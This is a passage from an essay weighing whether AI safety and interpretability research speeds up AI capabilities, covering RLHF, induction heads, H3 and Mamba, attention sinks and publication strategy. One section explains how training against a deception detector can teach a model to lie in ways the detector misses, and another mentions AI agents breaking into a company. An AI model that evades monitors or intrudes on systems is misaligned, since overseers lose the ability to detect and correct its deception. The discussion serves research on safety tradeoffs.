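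Question 8 conflicts with the pay test. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a loss of economic utility as a weakness, because companies under competitive pressure are unlikely to adopt a costly method unless regulations require it. Their example is adversarial training, which makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on deliberately altered images, but also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images and makes training more expensive. They wrote in 2022 that, for these reasons, most real-world image classifiers were not trained this way. Few companies want adversarial training, so it does well on the pay test but can't protect many people.

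Another of their examples suggests applying the test to everything a project produces. Jiminy Cricket is a set of 25 text-based games for measuring whether AI agents behave morally, and a company hoping to build a stronger model would have little use for it. But the games' creators also modified a popular software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently, so that their experiments would run in reasonable time, and a company might well have wanted that faster code. The creators judged the effect small because other tools already offered similar speedups.

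### Commercial value and rediscovery

If a company would pay for a result because it would improve its products, that counts against doing the work. But the company might also pay its own staff to look for the result, and they might soon find it. An outside researcher would then do little to speed up AI development, and would also add little safety, since the company would have had the safety benefit anyway.

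*When is AI safety research harmful* applies this reasoning to whole kinds of research. Highly theoretical safety work probably wouldn't happen otherwise, so it adds to the total, while empirical safety work has a smaller counterfactual effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly expect problems to be neglected when they involve values that economic preferences leave out, rare catastrophes, or harms that affect everyone a little. On either reading, a project that no company would pay for looks attractive, but the readings differ on how harmful a project is when a company would pay for it.

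Suppose a team studies why RLHF makes some models flatter their users. It expects to produce two results. The first is a filter that removes the feedback responsible, which would also let a company buy less feedback. The second is an explanation of how flattery develops into hiding mistakes. The filter would advance alignment by one week and capabilities by two. The explanation would advance alignment by five weeks and wouldn't speed up capabilities. As in the earlier example, assume that one week of acceleration does as much harm as losing four weeks of alignment progress (*k* = 4). If a company would soon have found one of these results itself, assume that only a tenth of that result's effects are due to the team.

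| What a company would soon have found | Alignment progress, *a* | Acceleration, *c* | Harm, *k* × *c* | Net effect in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither result | 6 | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| Both results | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Only the filter | 5.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +4.3 |

If the company would have found both results anyway, the project still fails, because rediscovery shrinks the benefit and the harm by the same proportion. The project does less damage, but it is also nearly a waste of the team's time. It passes only if the company would have found the filter but missed the explanation, which is plausible because a company has an obvious reason to look for the filter. So "they would have found it anyway" is a good defence only if it applies to the commercial part of the work and not to the safety part. Even then, the team would do slightly better to study only the explanation, for a net effect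 of five weeks.

The figure of one tenth may underestimate the acceleration. A company that found the filter itself could keep it secret, whereas the team would probably publish it, making it available to every competitor. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* similarly argues that when public safety research replaces a company's own research, it saves money for every company that uses it. The author doesn't consider this very important, because the companies' safety budgets are small.

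The same post, written after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, argues that such incidents have given companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. It advises funders that work an AI company might produce within a couple of months anyway is much less useful to fund. If this is right, a company might now pay for a way to contain its agents simply to avoid another embarrassing break-in. Its interest is therefore weaker evidence of a capability gain than it was a few years ago, and stronger evidence that the company would do the work itself.

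The post also describes how the safety benefit could disappear even if nobody would have repeated the research. Visible failures make companies and governments more aware of the risks, which leads to more safety work and regulation. Research that prevents the failures removes some of that pressure. The author presents this as a simplified model and thinks it stops applying once AI systems could take over, because a failure might then leave nobody able to respond. The model also depends on people reacting usefully to small disasters, which they don't always do.

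### RLHF as a possible false alarm

A participant in the forum discussion *Alignment and capabilities* points out that if "capabilities" means anything that makes an AI more useful or desirable to a company, alignment research is a subset of capabilities research. Customers want a model that does what they ask. A test based on what companies want will therefore flag a lot of successful alignment work, including work that does little to bring dangerous systems closer.

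The best-known case is RLHF, which safety researchers developed as a step towards alignment and companies then spent heavily on. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought in 2022 that research of this kind predictably improved capabilities as a side effect, since users prefer smarter models. They suggested modelling more lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), a post that set off a long argument. He says that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in the problems that would remain once somebody managed it. He thought researchers had to get the basic method working before they could study its failures properly. More ambitious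 proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, also use many of the same techniques.

His reply to the worry about acceleration is largely that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He thought RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, because imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy good examples, worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more important, it became more certain that someone else would have developed it. He added that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, so investment would have come later but grown more abruptly. In a footnote added long afterwards, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

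If "a few" means three and *k* is again 4, the harm is 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 weeks of alignment progress. Several years of work on a central alignment method could easily have produced more progress than that, so on Christiano's figures the pay test would have given a false alarm.

A critic who replied to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the effect was far larger. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. The critic also doubted that others would soon have done the same, because no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (a gap the critic put at a year and a half, though it was nearer two and a half). The critic set aside Anthropic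 because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Christiano answered that RLHF had made only a modest difference when people compared two versions of OpenAI's model, one with RLHF and one that had learned from examples alone. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was an easy-to-use conversational assistant and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought the public would have found out eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected to the critic's way of assigning credit. If OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and the invention of the transformer each received credit on this scale, the total would far exceed all AI investment.

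Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* agreed with him that RLHF would have been rediscovered. The commenter believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and argued that the team would have done RLHF or something equally good without the earlier work. But the commenter thought the best argument that the research had little impact was that most of the follow-up work hadn't gone well with GPT-3. If so, the safety benefit of having RLHF early was also smaller than its developers had hoped.

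Christiano's comparison of the two models is good evidence that a company could have made a popular chatbot without RLHF, which weakens the $10 billion estimate. But the long gap before ChatGPT counts against his argument, because it suggests that others might have taken years to develop the method. RLHF is now a routine part of training chat assistants, often alongside reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, so a safety researcher who avoided basic RLHF today would not delay anyone.

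### Results with no buyer yet

The RLHF argument also shows how the pay test can miss valuable research. The critic allowed that this memory might be wrong, but recalled Christiano arguing before ChatGPT that a lack of RLHF was unlikely to be holding back commercial use of AI. Otherwise, the argument went, more people interested in capabilities would have been working on it. If the critic is right about how much RLHF contributed, companies had overlooked something very valuable for several years. Anyone who had applied the pay test by looking at what companies were paying for would have overlooked it too.

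Theory is especially likely to pass the test and still accelerate AI progress later, because companies may not pay for it until someone builds on it, as with Anthropic's work on induction heads. Participants in the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* disagreed about how often this happens. One said that someone who wanted to build artificial general intelligence as fast as possible should do a good deal of interpretability research, and would probably want to hire Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic. This participant said that machine learning courses often use Olah's work, so people clearly think it makes them better engineers.

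Another participant replied that courses use Olah's work because it is interesting and well presented, and that good engineers would more likely recommend reading about debugging or software libraries. This participant thought researchers who aren't trying to get more out of SGD probably won't do so by accident, since it is difficult and many people are already trying. The sceptic and Olah's admirer discussed a bet on whether a survey of good engineers would put any of Olah's interpretability work among the ten most recommended things to read. The sceptic put the odds at about four to one against, and even the admirer wanted favourable odds before betting that it would, so they were not far apart on this narrow point.

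Such a survey would miss the kind of influence that worries people most. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* compares Olah's work to a well-liked linear algebra textbook, which has surely helped machine learning researchers although nobody can name a result that depended on it. A sceptic replies that benefits this diffuse are indeed hard to attribute, but concludes that organisations that respond to incentives tend to neglect such work. The sceptic also doubts that interpretability has shaped many engineers' intuitions and asks for an example.

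Both points are reasons not to rely on the test when judging theoretical research. If companies neglect research with diffuse benefits, their lack of interest is poor evidence that the research is harmless. Their lack of interest is better evidence that nobody else will do the research soon, so any good or harm it does is more likely to be due to the people who chose to do it.

The answer may also change as a field improves. Another participant in the 2023 discussion thought interpretability research contributed almost nothing to AI capabilities because it didn't yet work well. They wanted tools good enough for a person to see how the Go-playing program AlphaGo chooses its moves and write an equivalent program by hand. Any AI company would find such tools valuable, but the participant also thought alignment requires about this level of understanding.

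### Why companies fund interpretability

AI companies employ interpretability researchers, which may be evidence that they would pay for the results. *A rocket interpretability analogy* warns that commercial incentives steer idealistic researchers towards safety work that is dual-use or even mainly good for capabilities. It compares this work to NASA's rockets, which had much in common with military missiles. A commenter disputed the history, noting that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles and that NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets. The post's author replied that NASA would probably have had a much smaller budget without the overlap.

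Participants in the 2023 discussion had a similar argument about Anthropic. One guessed that its interpretability team was under substantial pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company with capabilities. This pressure needn't come as orders, since people like to do work that excites their colleagues. Another thought the team probably chose its research directions with almost complete autonomy, and that the company influenced it mostly through hiring and culture. According to one participant's summary of a separate comment by Olah, Anthropic sought capability advances for benefits such as better insight into safety or a stronger competitive position, not for their own sake.

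Commenters on *A rocket interpretability analogy* suggest several reasons for funding the work that have little to do with using the results. Interpretability offers well-defined projects with quick feedback, and it is similar enough to ordinary machine learning for a company's leaders to judge it. Safety research in general can attract talented staff and make a company look responsible to regulators. Interpretability also teaches people skills they can later use on commercial models, although commenters disagreed about whether companies hire for this reason. One found it plausible for junior posts at Anthropic but doubted it for Google DeepMind. The same commenter guessed that direct commercial value accounts for less than half of the funding for company teams that focus on preventing an AI takeover.

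These are informal guesses, some from people who seem to know the companies well. If they are roughly right, a company may pay for an interpretability team without expecting to use most of its findings, so the team's existence is weak evidence that any particular finding would speed up AI.

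## Is analysing trained models safer than improving training?

The main reason to think that analysing trained models is safer than improving training is that its findings take more steps to turn into better models. Most interpretability research describes models that already exist. Knowing which part of a language model recognises French isn't enough for a developer to train a better model. Someone would first have to notice a weakness in how the model handles French, design a fix and test it in a new training run. A developer who hears of a better optimiser can skip most of these steps and start using it.

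In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan use a finer scale. They put foundational insights at the top and the discovery of one more circuit near the bottom. Detection methods such as probing fall in between and rarely have major implications for how people build models. (A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a model's activations contain some piece of information, such as whether a statement is true.) All three kinds of result can come from analysing a trained model, so the scale separates projects that the rule treats alike. It can also separate projects on the same topic. For example, Hobbhahn and Chan think a method that only separates a model's overlapping concepts is less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into why transformers overlap them.

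They also doubt that interpretability's good record will last. They think its potential to improve capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment, so capability gains may follow once it works better. One researcher they consulted expected that understanding models well enough to detect deception properly would carry a high risk of massive capability gains, because people had found current architectures largely by guesswork and probably hadn't come close to the best ones.

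### Methods that make networks worse

Casper pointed out that making a network more interpretable often makes it worse at its task. His examples included compression, adversarial training, dividing a network into modules, and forcing its information through a narrow layer. He allowed for exceptions, such as model-editing tools and some architectures, but thought the trade-off made it especially important to publish interpretability work.

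Most of the methods on his list change how developers build or train a network, so a researcher who followed the rule strictly would avoid them. Yet these methods are unlikely to speed up AI, because they weaken the model and few developers want that. Developers' reluctance to use them also limits their benefits, as it did for adversarial training.

A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about the H3 language-model design, proposed taking advantage of this trade-off by developing models so different from leading neural networks that improvements to one kind would be little use to the other. The new models would be easier to interpret and less capable, but still useful for some tasks. The commenter had been working on spectral methods, which analyse data through the eigenvectors of a matrix, as Google's PageRank does with links between web pages. These methods had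 worked well for testing the security of small ciphers, but the commenter didn't know how to replace deep networks with them. Another participant liked the idea but thought a slower path to powerful AI wouldn't matter unless somebody also slowed down the faster ones.

### How researchers found induction heads

The best-documented case of analysis leading to a capability gain began when researchers at Anthropic tried to explain very small transformers. A transformer contains many attention heads, which score the earlier tokens for relevance to each token and copy information from those with high scores. The researchers studied models with only one or two layers of these heads. In the two-layer models, they found pairs of heads that together continue a repeated pattern, and named them induction heads.

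Suppose a model reads "Ada Lovelace met Babbage. Ada" and each word is one token. It can predict the next word in three steps:

1. A head in the first layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Lovelace" now carries the record "preceded by Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", a head in the next layer searches for a token with that record and finds "Lovelace".
3. This second head copies "Lovelace" forward, which makes the model more likely to predict it.

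The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never appeared together in the training data, so it doesn't depend on a memorised list of names.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then investigated whether these heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. The paper measured this ability as the average loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss on the 50th. If those losses were 2.6 and 3.0, for example, the score would be −0.4. A more negative score means the model gained more from the extra context.

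"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply early in training, as the induction heads formed, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. Switching off the heads in small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

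Later work has added causal evidence for somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off every induction head in three language models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then did no better than chance, while the model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

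Anthropic's team found induction heads by analysing trained models, but much of the evidence that the heads matter came from observing training and altering it. Olsson and colleagues did this for safety reasons. If a useful ability can appear abruptly during training, a dangerous one might too, and they hoped that studying one abrupt change closely would help with others. The project would be hard to classify under a rule that separates analysis from training, even without considering how its results might be used.

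### From recall tests to H3 and Hyena

Attention takes a lot of computation for long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. A text ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, which they update at each new token. By 2022 they worked well on audio and other signals but were clearly worse than transformers at language.

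Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two artificial tasks inspired by the work of Olsson and colleagues to find out what the state space models lacked. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears twice in a sequence, and the model has to repeat the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". The two existing state space designs they tested did poorly, especially on the induction-head task. The researchers concluded that these designs could not remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens that are far apart.

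They designed the H3 layer to supply both. For its simplest form, the calculation is

output = *Q* ⊙ Diagonal(Shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are three learned transformations of the input, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers item by item. Shift is a state space model that remembers the last few tokens, and Diagonal is one that can hold information for the rest of the text. In the recall example, when the layer reaches "2", Shift still holds the preceding "a". The first multiplication therefore lets "2" through to Diagonal, which stores it. When "a" appears again, the multiplication by *Q* releases the stored "2".

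The table shows how the designs did on the two tasks and on ordinary web text. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Design | Induction-head task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
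| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Fu and colleagues trained hybrids of H3 and attention with up to 2.7 billion weights. The hybrids matched or beat transformers of similar size on most tasks in a standard language benchmark. A hybrid with 1.3 billion weights generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

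Hyena, which appeared two months later, generalises H3 by allowing more rounds of multiplication and a more flexible way of combining distant tokens. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and credit associative recall with guiding the design of H3. They made the recall task harder by using longer sequences and larger vocabularies. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena's accuracy was 97.2 per cent and H3's was 0.6 per cent.

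"Hyena Hierarchy" reported that Hyena equalled a transformer of about 355 million weights on ordinary text with roughly 20 per cent less training computation. At about 125 million weights, the saving was under 1 per cent. Hyena was also about twice as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on 64,000. On texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens it was slower, because it used the chips less efficiently.

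### Inspiration and counterfactual effect

Both teams acknowledged the influence of interpretability research, and Hobbhahn and Chan say that the researchers behind the two capability papers they mention confirmed it. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes a stronger statement from the Hyena paper, that the work "would not have been possible" without research on how transformers work. The acknowledgements in the paper's April 2023 version don't include that line. The Hyena researchers may have written it elsewhere, but people often thank their predecessors in these terms without considering what they would have done without that earlier work.

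Much of what went into H3 predates the discovery of induction heads. Fu and colleagues took associative recall from a 2016 paper on neural networks with fast-changing weights, and they based the layer's structure loosely on linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute and that other researchers had proposed in 2020. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) traces research on associative recall back to 1969. Olsson and colleagues had argued that abilities of this kind account for most in-context learning, which gave designers a reason to take a simple recall test seriously. That argument may well have saved the H3 team some time, but it is much less clear that nobody would have tried the test without it.

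The perplexity figures also suggest a fairly small effect on the most useful version of the design. Without attention, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3 points, but the gap fell to 0.2 once both designs had two attention layers. Adding a little attention to an older state space model therefore gave most of the H3 hybrid's advantage over those models, and the Gated State Spaces paper had already tried such hybrids. Induction heads contributed even less to the speed gains. State space models generate text quickly because they don't look back at every earlier token, and Fu and colleagues sped up training with a separate algorithm that makes better use of the hardware.

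The recall test turned out to be misleading. Arora and colleagues, some of whom had worked on H3 and Hyena, trained 17 models and found that designs of this kind were still worse than attention at predicting text. Tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier phrase made up only 6.4 per cent of the text but accounted for 82 per cent of the gap on average. An attention model with 70 million weights predicted these tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

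H3 and Hyena had passed the earlier tests because the tests were too easy. Each sequence required only one recall, always at the same place and from a small vocabulary, whereas ordinary text requires several recalls at unpredictable distances. Arora and colleagues designed a harder test and used it to develop hybrids that closed 97.4 per cent of the gap. The idea taken from interpretability therefore helped designers find a real weakness, but it also led them to believe for about a year that they had fixed it.

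### The designs by 2026

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* said in September 2023 that the H3 and Hyena architectures would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, and that their kind seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. A commenter added that researchers had credited interpretability with other advances before, but knew of none that had lasted as models grew. The commenter expected this because attempts to build extra structure into networks usually lose to simpler methods with more computing power. But some structures have lasted, and another participant named skip connections, which let information bypass a layer, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range.

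The family did better than these comments suggest, mainly through a successor. In December 2023, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) combined the H3 design, which Dao had also worked on, with another standard part of the transformer in a single repeated block. Earlier state space models updated their summary by the same rule at every token. Mamba varies the rule with the token, so a model can keep relevant information and discard the rest. Gu and Dao motivated this change partly with the induction-head task, as an example of what a fixed rule handles badly. They reported that Mamba generated text five times as fast as similar transformers, and that a Mamba model with 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size.

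By 2026 several companies had released models that combine attention with cheaper layers, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, which uses Mamba, and IBM's Granite 4.0. NVIDIA was still paying for research on the cheaper layers, such as *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), which builds on linear attention and cites Arora and colleagues. Commercial models can therefore be traced back through Mamba and H3 to research on induction heads. But these hybrids also descend from linear attention, which developed independently of that research, so companies would probably have had some kind of efficient hybrid anyway. The main uncertainty is whether they would have had them months later.

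Researchers now analyse the hybrids too. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the linear-attention layers determine what information is needed, and the ordinary attention layers then retrieve it. This finding describes trained models, but it could help a designer decide how many layers of each kind to use.

### Attention sinks

In a second case, an observation led more directly to a product. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that many attention heads in trained language models give a large share of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean. They called these tokens attention sinks. A head's attention scores have to add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the attention has to go somewhere. The first tokens are a convenient place because every later token can attend to them.

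This explained why models broke down when developers tried to save memory in long conversations by keeping only the most recent tokens. The breakdown began as soon as the first tokens were dropped. Xiao and colleagues kept four initial tokens along with the recent ones, and the models went on producing fluent text over millions of tokens without retraining. The method keeps memory use low while the model runs, but the model still can't remember the discarded text.

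Model designers later addressed the cause of the sinks. OpenAI gave each attention head in its 2025 open models a learned number that lets the head attend to nothing. Alibaba's Qwen team added a gate that can shut off a head's output, and found that the gate greatly weakened the sinks and improved performance.

This case is weaker evidence about safety research than it looks, because Xiao and colleagues looked inside the models in order to make them run more efficiently. The pay test would have flagged their project from the start. The case is better evidence against the rule's reasoning, because the observation led almost directly to an efficiency gain. When a description of a trained model explains why something fails, it often also suggests how to fix it.

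### Analysis that is meant to change training

Some safety researchers study models in order to change how developers train them. Hoogland runs Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. In 2025 he and his co-authors, including Murfet, built on his view that alignment depends mainly on the choice of training data. They expect patterns in the data to determine the shape of the loss landscape, which is the loss for every possible setting of the weights. That shape affects the order in which a network learns things, and so the algorithms it ends up with. If researchers could work backwards from a property they want in the finished model, they could calculate which data would produce it.

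They think this is necessary because two models can behave alike on the training data and differently elsewhere. A developer who checks only the training data can't tell which of the two a training run has produced. But under their proposed solution, analysis would be useful exactly to the extent that it lets developers control training.

In 2026 two of Hoogland's co-authors, George Wang and Murfet, reported a first demonstration. They measured how the internal structure of a small language model responds to slight changes in the mix of training data, then used the measurements to choose which data to give more weight. This way they could make the circuit behind induction heads form earlier or later. In a separate task about matching brackets, where more than one algorithm fits the training data perfectly, they could influence which one the network learned.

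The bracket experiment is close to what alignment researchers need, since a developer would like to choose an honest solution over a deceptive one that scores equally well. The other experiment has a more obvious commercial use, because a company might save computing power if it could make useful abilities form earlier in a large model. Nobody has shown that the method works at that scale, but the same measurements would be useful for both alignment and saving computing power.

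A ban on such work would also exclude some of the most promising uses of interpretability, such as adding persona vectors during fine-tuning. Hobbhahn and Chan's scale handles these cases a little better than the rule, because it would class a vector for one trait as a narrow result and a general method for choosing what a network learns as a foundational insight, even if the method came entirely from studying existing models.

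Analysis may also be harmful when its subject is related to alignment. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* worried about research into situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Safety researchers want to know when models have it, but someone could use the findings to give models more of it. In reply, another participant doubted that studying models' internals would add much here, since researchers could probably learn more from behavioural tests.

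### Training against a detector

Developers can use interpretability more directly in training by rewarding a model according to what a detector finds in its activations. In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire trained a language model this way to make fewer false claims. The method is attractive because checking activations costs far less than having people check every answer.

The usual objection is that such training can make the detector less reliable. Suppose a model lies in 100 of 1,000 answers and a detector catches 90 of the lies. After training, the detector flags only 5 of 1,000 answers, all of them lies. If it still catches 90 per cent of lies, the model now lies about 6 times. But if training has changed the model's activations so that the detector catches only 10 per cent, the model lies 50 times. The developer can't tell these two cases apart from the flags alone.

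The developer needs a second test that wasn't used in training to tell these cases apart. It may also help to run the detector on a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the new model's answers, because training then can't change the activations the detector uses. The new model could still learn to word its lies so that the frozen copy's activations don't reveal them.

Hobbhahn and Chan similarly worry that if researchers publish good tools for detecting deception, companies may train against them and end up with models that avoid only the kinds of deception the tools can find. They recommend keeping some safety tests in reserve. That advice complicates the low risk they assign to detection methods, because a published detector may do little to improve capabilities but still lose much of its value for safety.

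Nanda thinks researchers should try this kind of training anyway. He expects that using interpretability to assist RLHF would easily improve both capabilities and alignment, and he thinks it is important to learn whether the method works or merely breaks the interpretability tools and makes a model's failures harder to see. This seems right for experiments on small models, where a broken detector does little damage and the result would help others decide whether to rely on the method. The argument is weaker for a company's most capable model, because the developer may have no other good way to check it for deception.

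## When does delaying or withholding an efficiency finding help?

Research on alignment sometimes produces a cheaper way to train models, as the work on inoculation prompting did. By then it is too late to choose a different question, so the researcher has to decide who should hear about the result, and when. Hobbhahn and Chan's answer is differential publishing, or matching the audience to the risk. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* they describe four levels, in order of increasing effort and readership:

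1. Send a private document to a few people who would benefit from it and will keep it confidential.
2. Post the result on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, public websites where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment.
3. Put a paper on arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. Academics rarely count a blog post as research, however good it is.
4. Submit the paper to a leading conference, which brings academic reputation and a wider, more mixed readership.

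Results can jump between levels. Nanda's research on grokking spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

The main reason for sharing a finding with a small audience first is that a researcher can widen the audience later but can't shrink it. Hobbhahn and Chan imagine someone who publishes a basic insight into neural networks and then hears that a company is using it to make its models more capable. Deleting the post would achieve little, because readers may have saved copies, and anyone who remembers the method can rebuild it. Hobbhahn and Chan also think most of a project's direct alignment benefit comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics. If so, a private document shared with that community can provide much of that benefit while reaching few people who would use the result to build stronger models.

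However, they expect alignment to need many people who build on one another's work, including newcomers, and private circles usually leave newcomers out. Researchers also check their findings more carefully when they expect to publish, and publishing gets them feedback from outside readers.

One commenter on the post thought publishing was clearly worthwhile because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities that anything that helps interpretability does a lot for its relative progress. The commenter on H3 started from the same imbalance and gave almost the opposite advice. Whether to publish also depends on which group can use the result, and an efficiency finding is mainly useful to capabilities researchers.

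Casper would often avoid the dilemma by not doing work that is too risky to publish, since other people may misuse or copy it. He thinks risky work should be done only by people who don't stand to profit from it. This is good advice for a project that aims at efficiency from the start, but it doesn't help a researcher who discovers a cheaper training method by accident and must then either publish or withhold it.

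### A closed network

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk nonprofit, told Hobbhahn and Chan that if he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large interpretability community that shares all its work internally and none of it with the rest of the world. Its members would promise not to use the research to advance capabilities until humanity understands intelligence well enough to do so wisely.

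Soares has also acknowledged that closing off research slows it down and would make it harder for the field to grow. He guessed that interpretability research was not yet close to findings that would significantly improve capabilities, but that it would produce them before it solved alignment and would have to become private at some point in between. He thought it was much more important for capability researchers to keep their own discoveries private.

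Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan printed, wanted the field to prepare for that moment early. He suggested vetting and non-disclosure agreements or, failing those, honour-based agreements. Otherwise researchers might have to set these up near the end, when time would be most precious.

It isn't obvious who could join such a network. A participant in the post's discussion pointed out that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. Academics have a different difficulty, because their careers depend on publications. A participant who had students at the University of Melbourne argued that academics will publish regardless, so it is better to recruit them to alignment, even though they would tend to choose dual-use topics. He expected that successful recruitment would also weaken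 the safety community's influence over publishing. A network that excluded both Anthropic and academics would lose many of the people it needs.

A finding is also more likely to leak when more people know it. The AI safety start-up Conjecture illustrated this in its 2022 *Internal Infohazard Policy* (an infohazard here is information that speeds up the arrival of advanced AI). If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. It rises to 74 per cent if each person is 99 per cent reliable and falls to 4 per cent if each is 90 per cent reliable.

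### What a delay buys

Withholding a finding delays its spread only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Suppose the researcher plans to publish after *D* months, and others rediscover the finding at a constant rate of *r* per month, so that rediscovery takes 1/*r* months on average. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* months is e⁻ʳᵗ. Adding up this chance over the whole period, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *D*, gives the average delay:

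average delay = (1 − e⁻ʳᴰ) / *r*

| Average time to rediscovery | Withheld for 3 months | Withheld for 6 months | Withheld for 12 months | Withheld for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.7 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 2 months | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The table shows average delays in months. If rediscovery takes two months on average, the first three months of secrecy provide more than three-quarters of the possible delay, and the next nine months add less than two weeks. If rediscovery averages a year, a long period of secrecy produces much more delay than a short one.

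The formula assumes that the rate of rediscovery stays constant and that everyone gets the finding as soon as anyone publishes or rediscovers it. The rate probably rises as related work accumulates, so secrecy is more effective in the early months than in the later ones. A company that rediscovers the finding may also keep it secret. AI companies have become quite secretive, and Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* says that the leading ones have stopped reporting even how many parameters (weights) their models have. If a company did keep the finding secret, smaller developers would wait longer than the formula predicts, but the company that matters most might already be using it.

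The formula also assumes that nobody leaks. A steady risk of leaks has the same effect as a higher rate of rediscovery, so one can add the two rates. Suppose 30 people know the finding, each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it secret for a year, and rediscovery would take 12 months on average. The average delay from a year's secrecy drops from 7.6 months to 4.4. If only five people know, the delay is 6.8 months. A small group therefore preserves most of the delay, while a network of hundreds would preserve very little unless its members were extremely reliable.

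Delaying a finding by several months delays AI by less than that. How much less depends partly on how much of AI progress comes from efficiency. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effect of training compute from those of shared technical progress, the developer's own methods and the particular model. Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The compute used for the best models grew about 5,000-fold, while shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5.

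If the 5,000-fold growth had been steady over the two and a half years, a finding that cut training compute by a fifth would have equalled roughly three weeks of that growth. A finding that cut compute tenfold, as Hobbhahn and Chan speculate a breakthrough on superposition might, would have equalled about eight months.

Such a saving also happens only once. If others would have made the discovery years before the first dangerous system is built, its developers will have the finding whether or not the original researcher withheld it. Publishing early then speeds up the system's arrival only through the work people have built on the finding in the meantime. But if developers are about to train the system, publishing could bring it forward by the full three weeks.

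Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous system arrives between early publication and the date when the finding would otherwise have spread. The expected acceleration from publishing is then 0.3 weeks. If each week of acceleration again means losing four weeks of alignment progress (*k* = 4), the harm is 1.2 weeks of progress. Withholding the finding is worthwhile if it sets alignment research back by less than that. This is probably the case for an ordinary efficiency trick that has no bearing on alignment, but keeping a theory that other alignment researchers need secret for a year could easily set them back by more.

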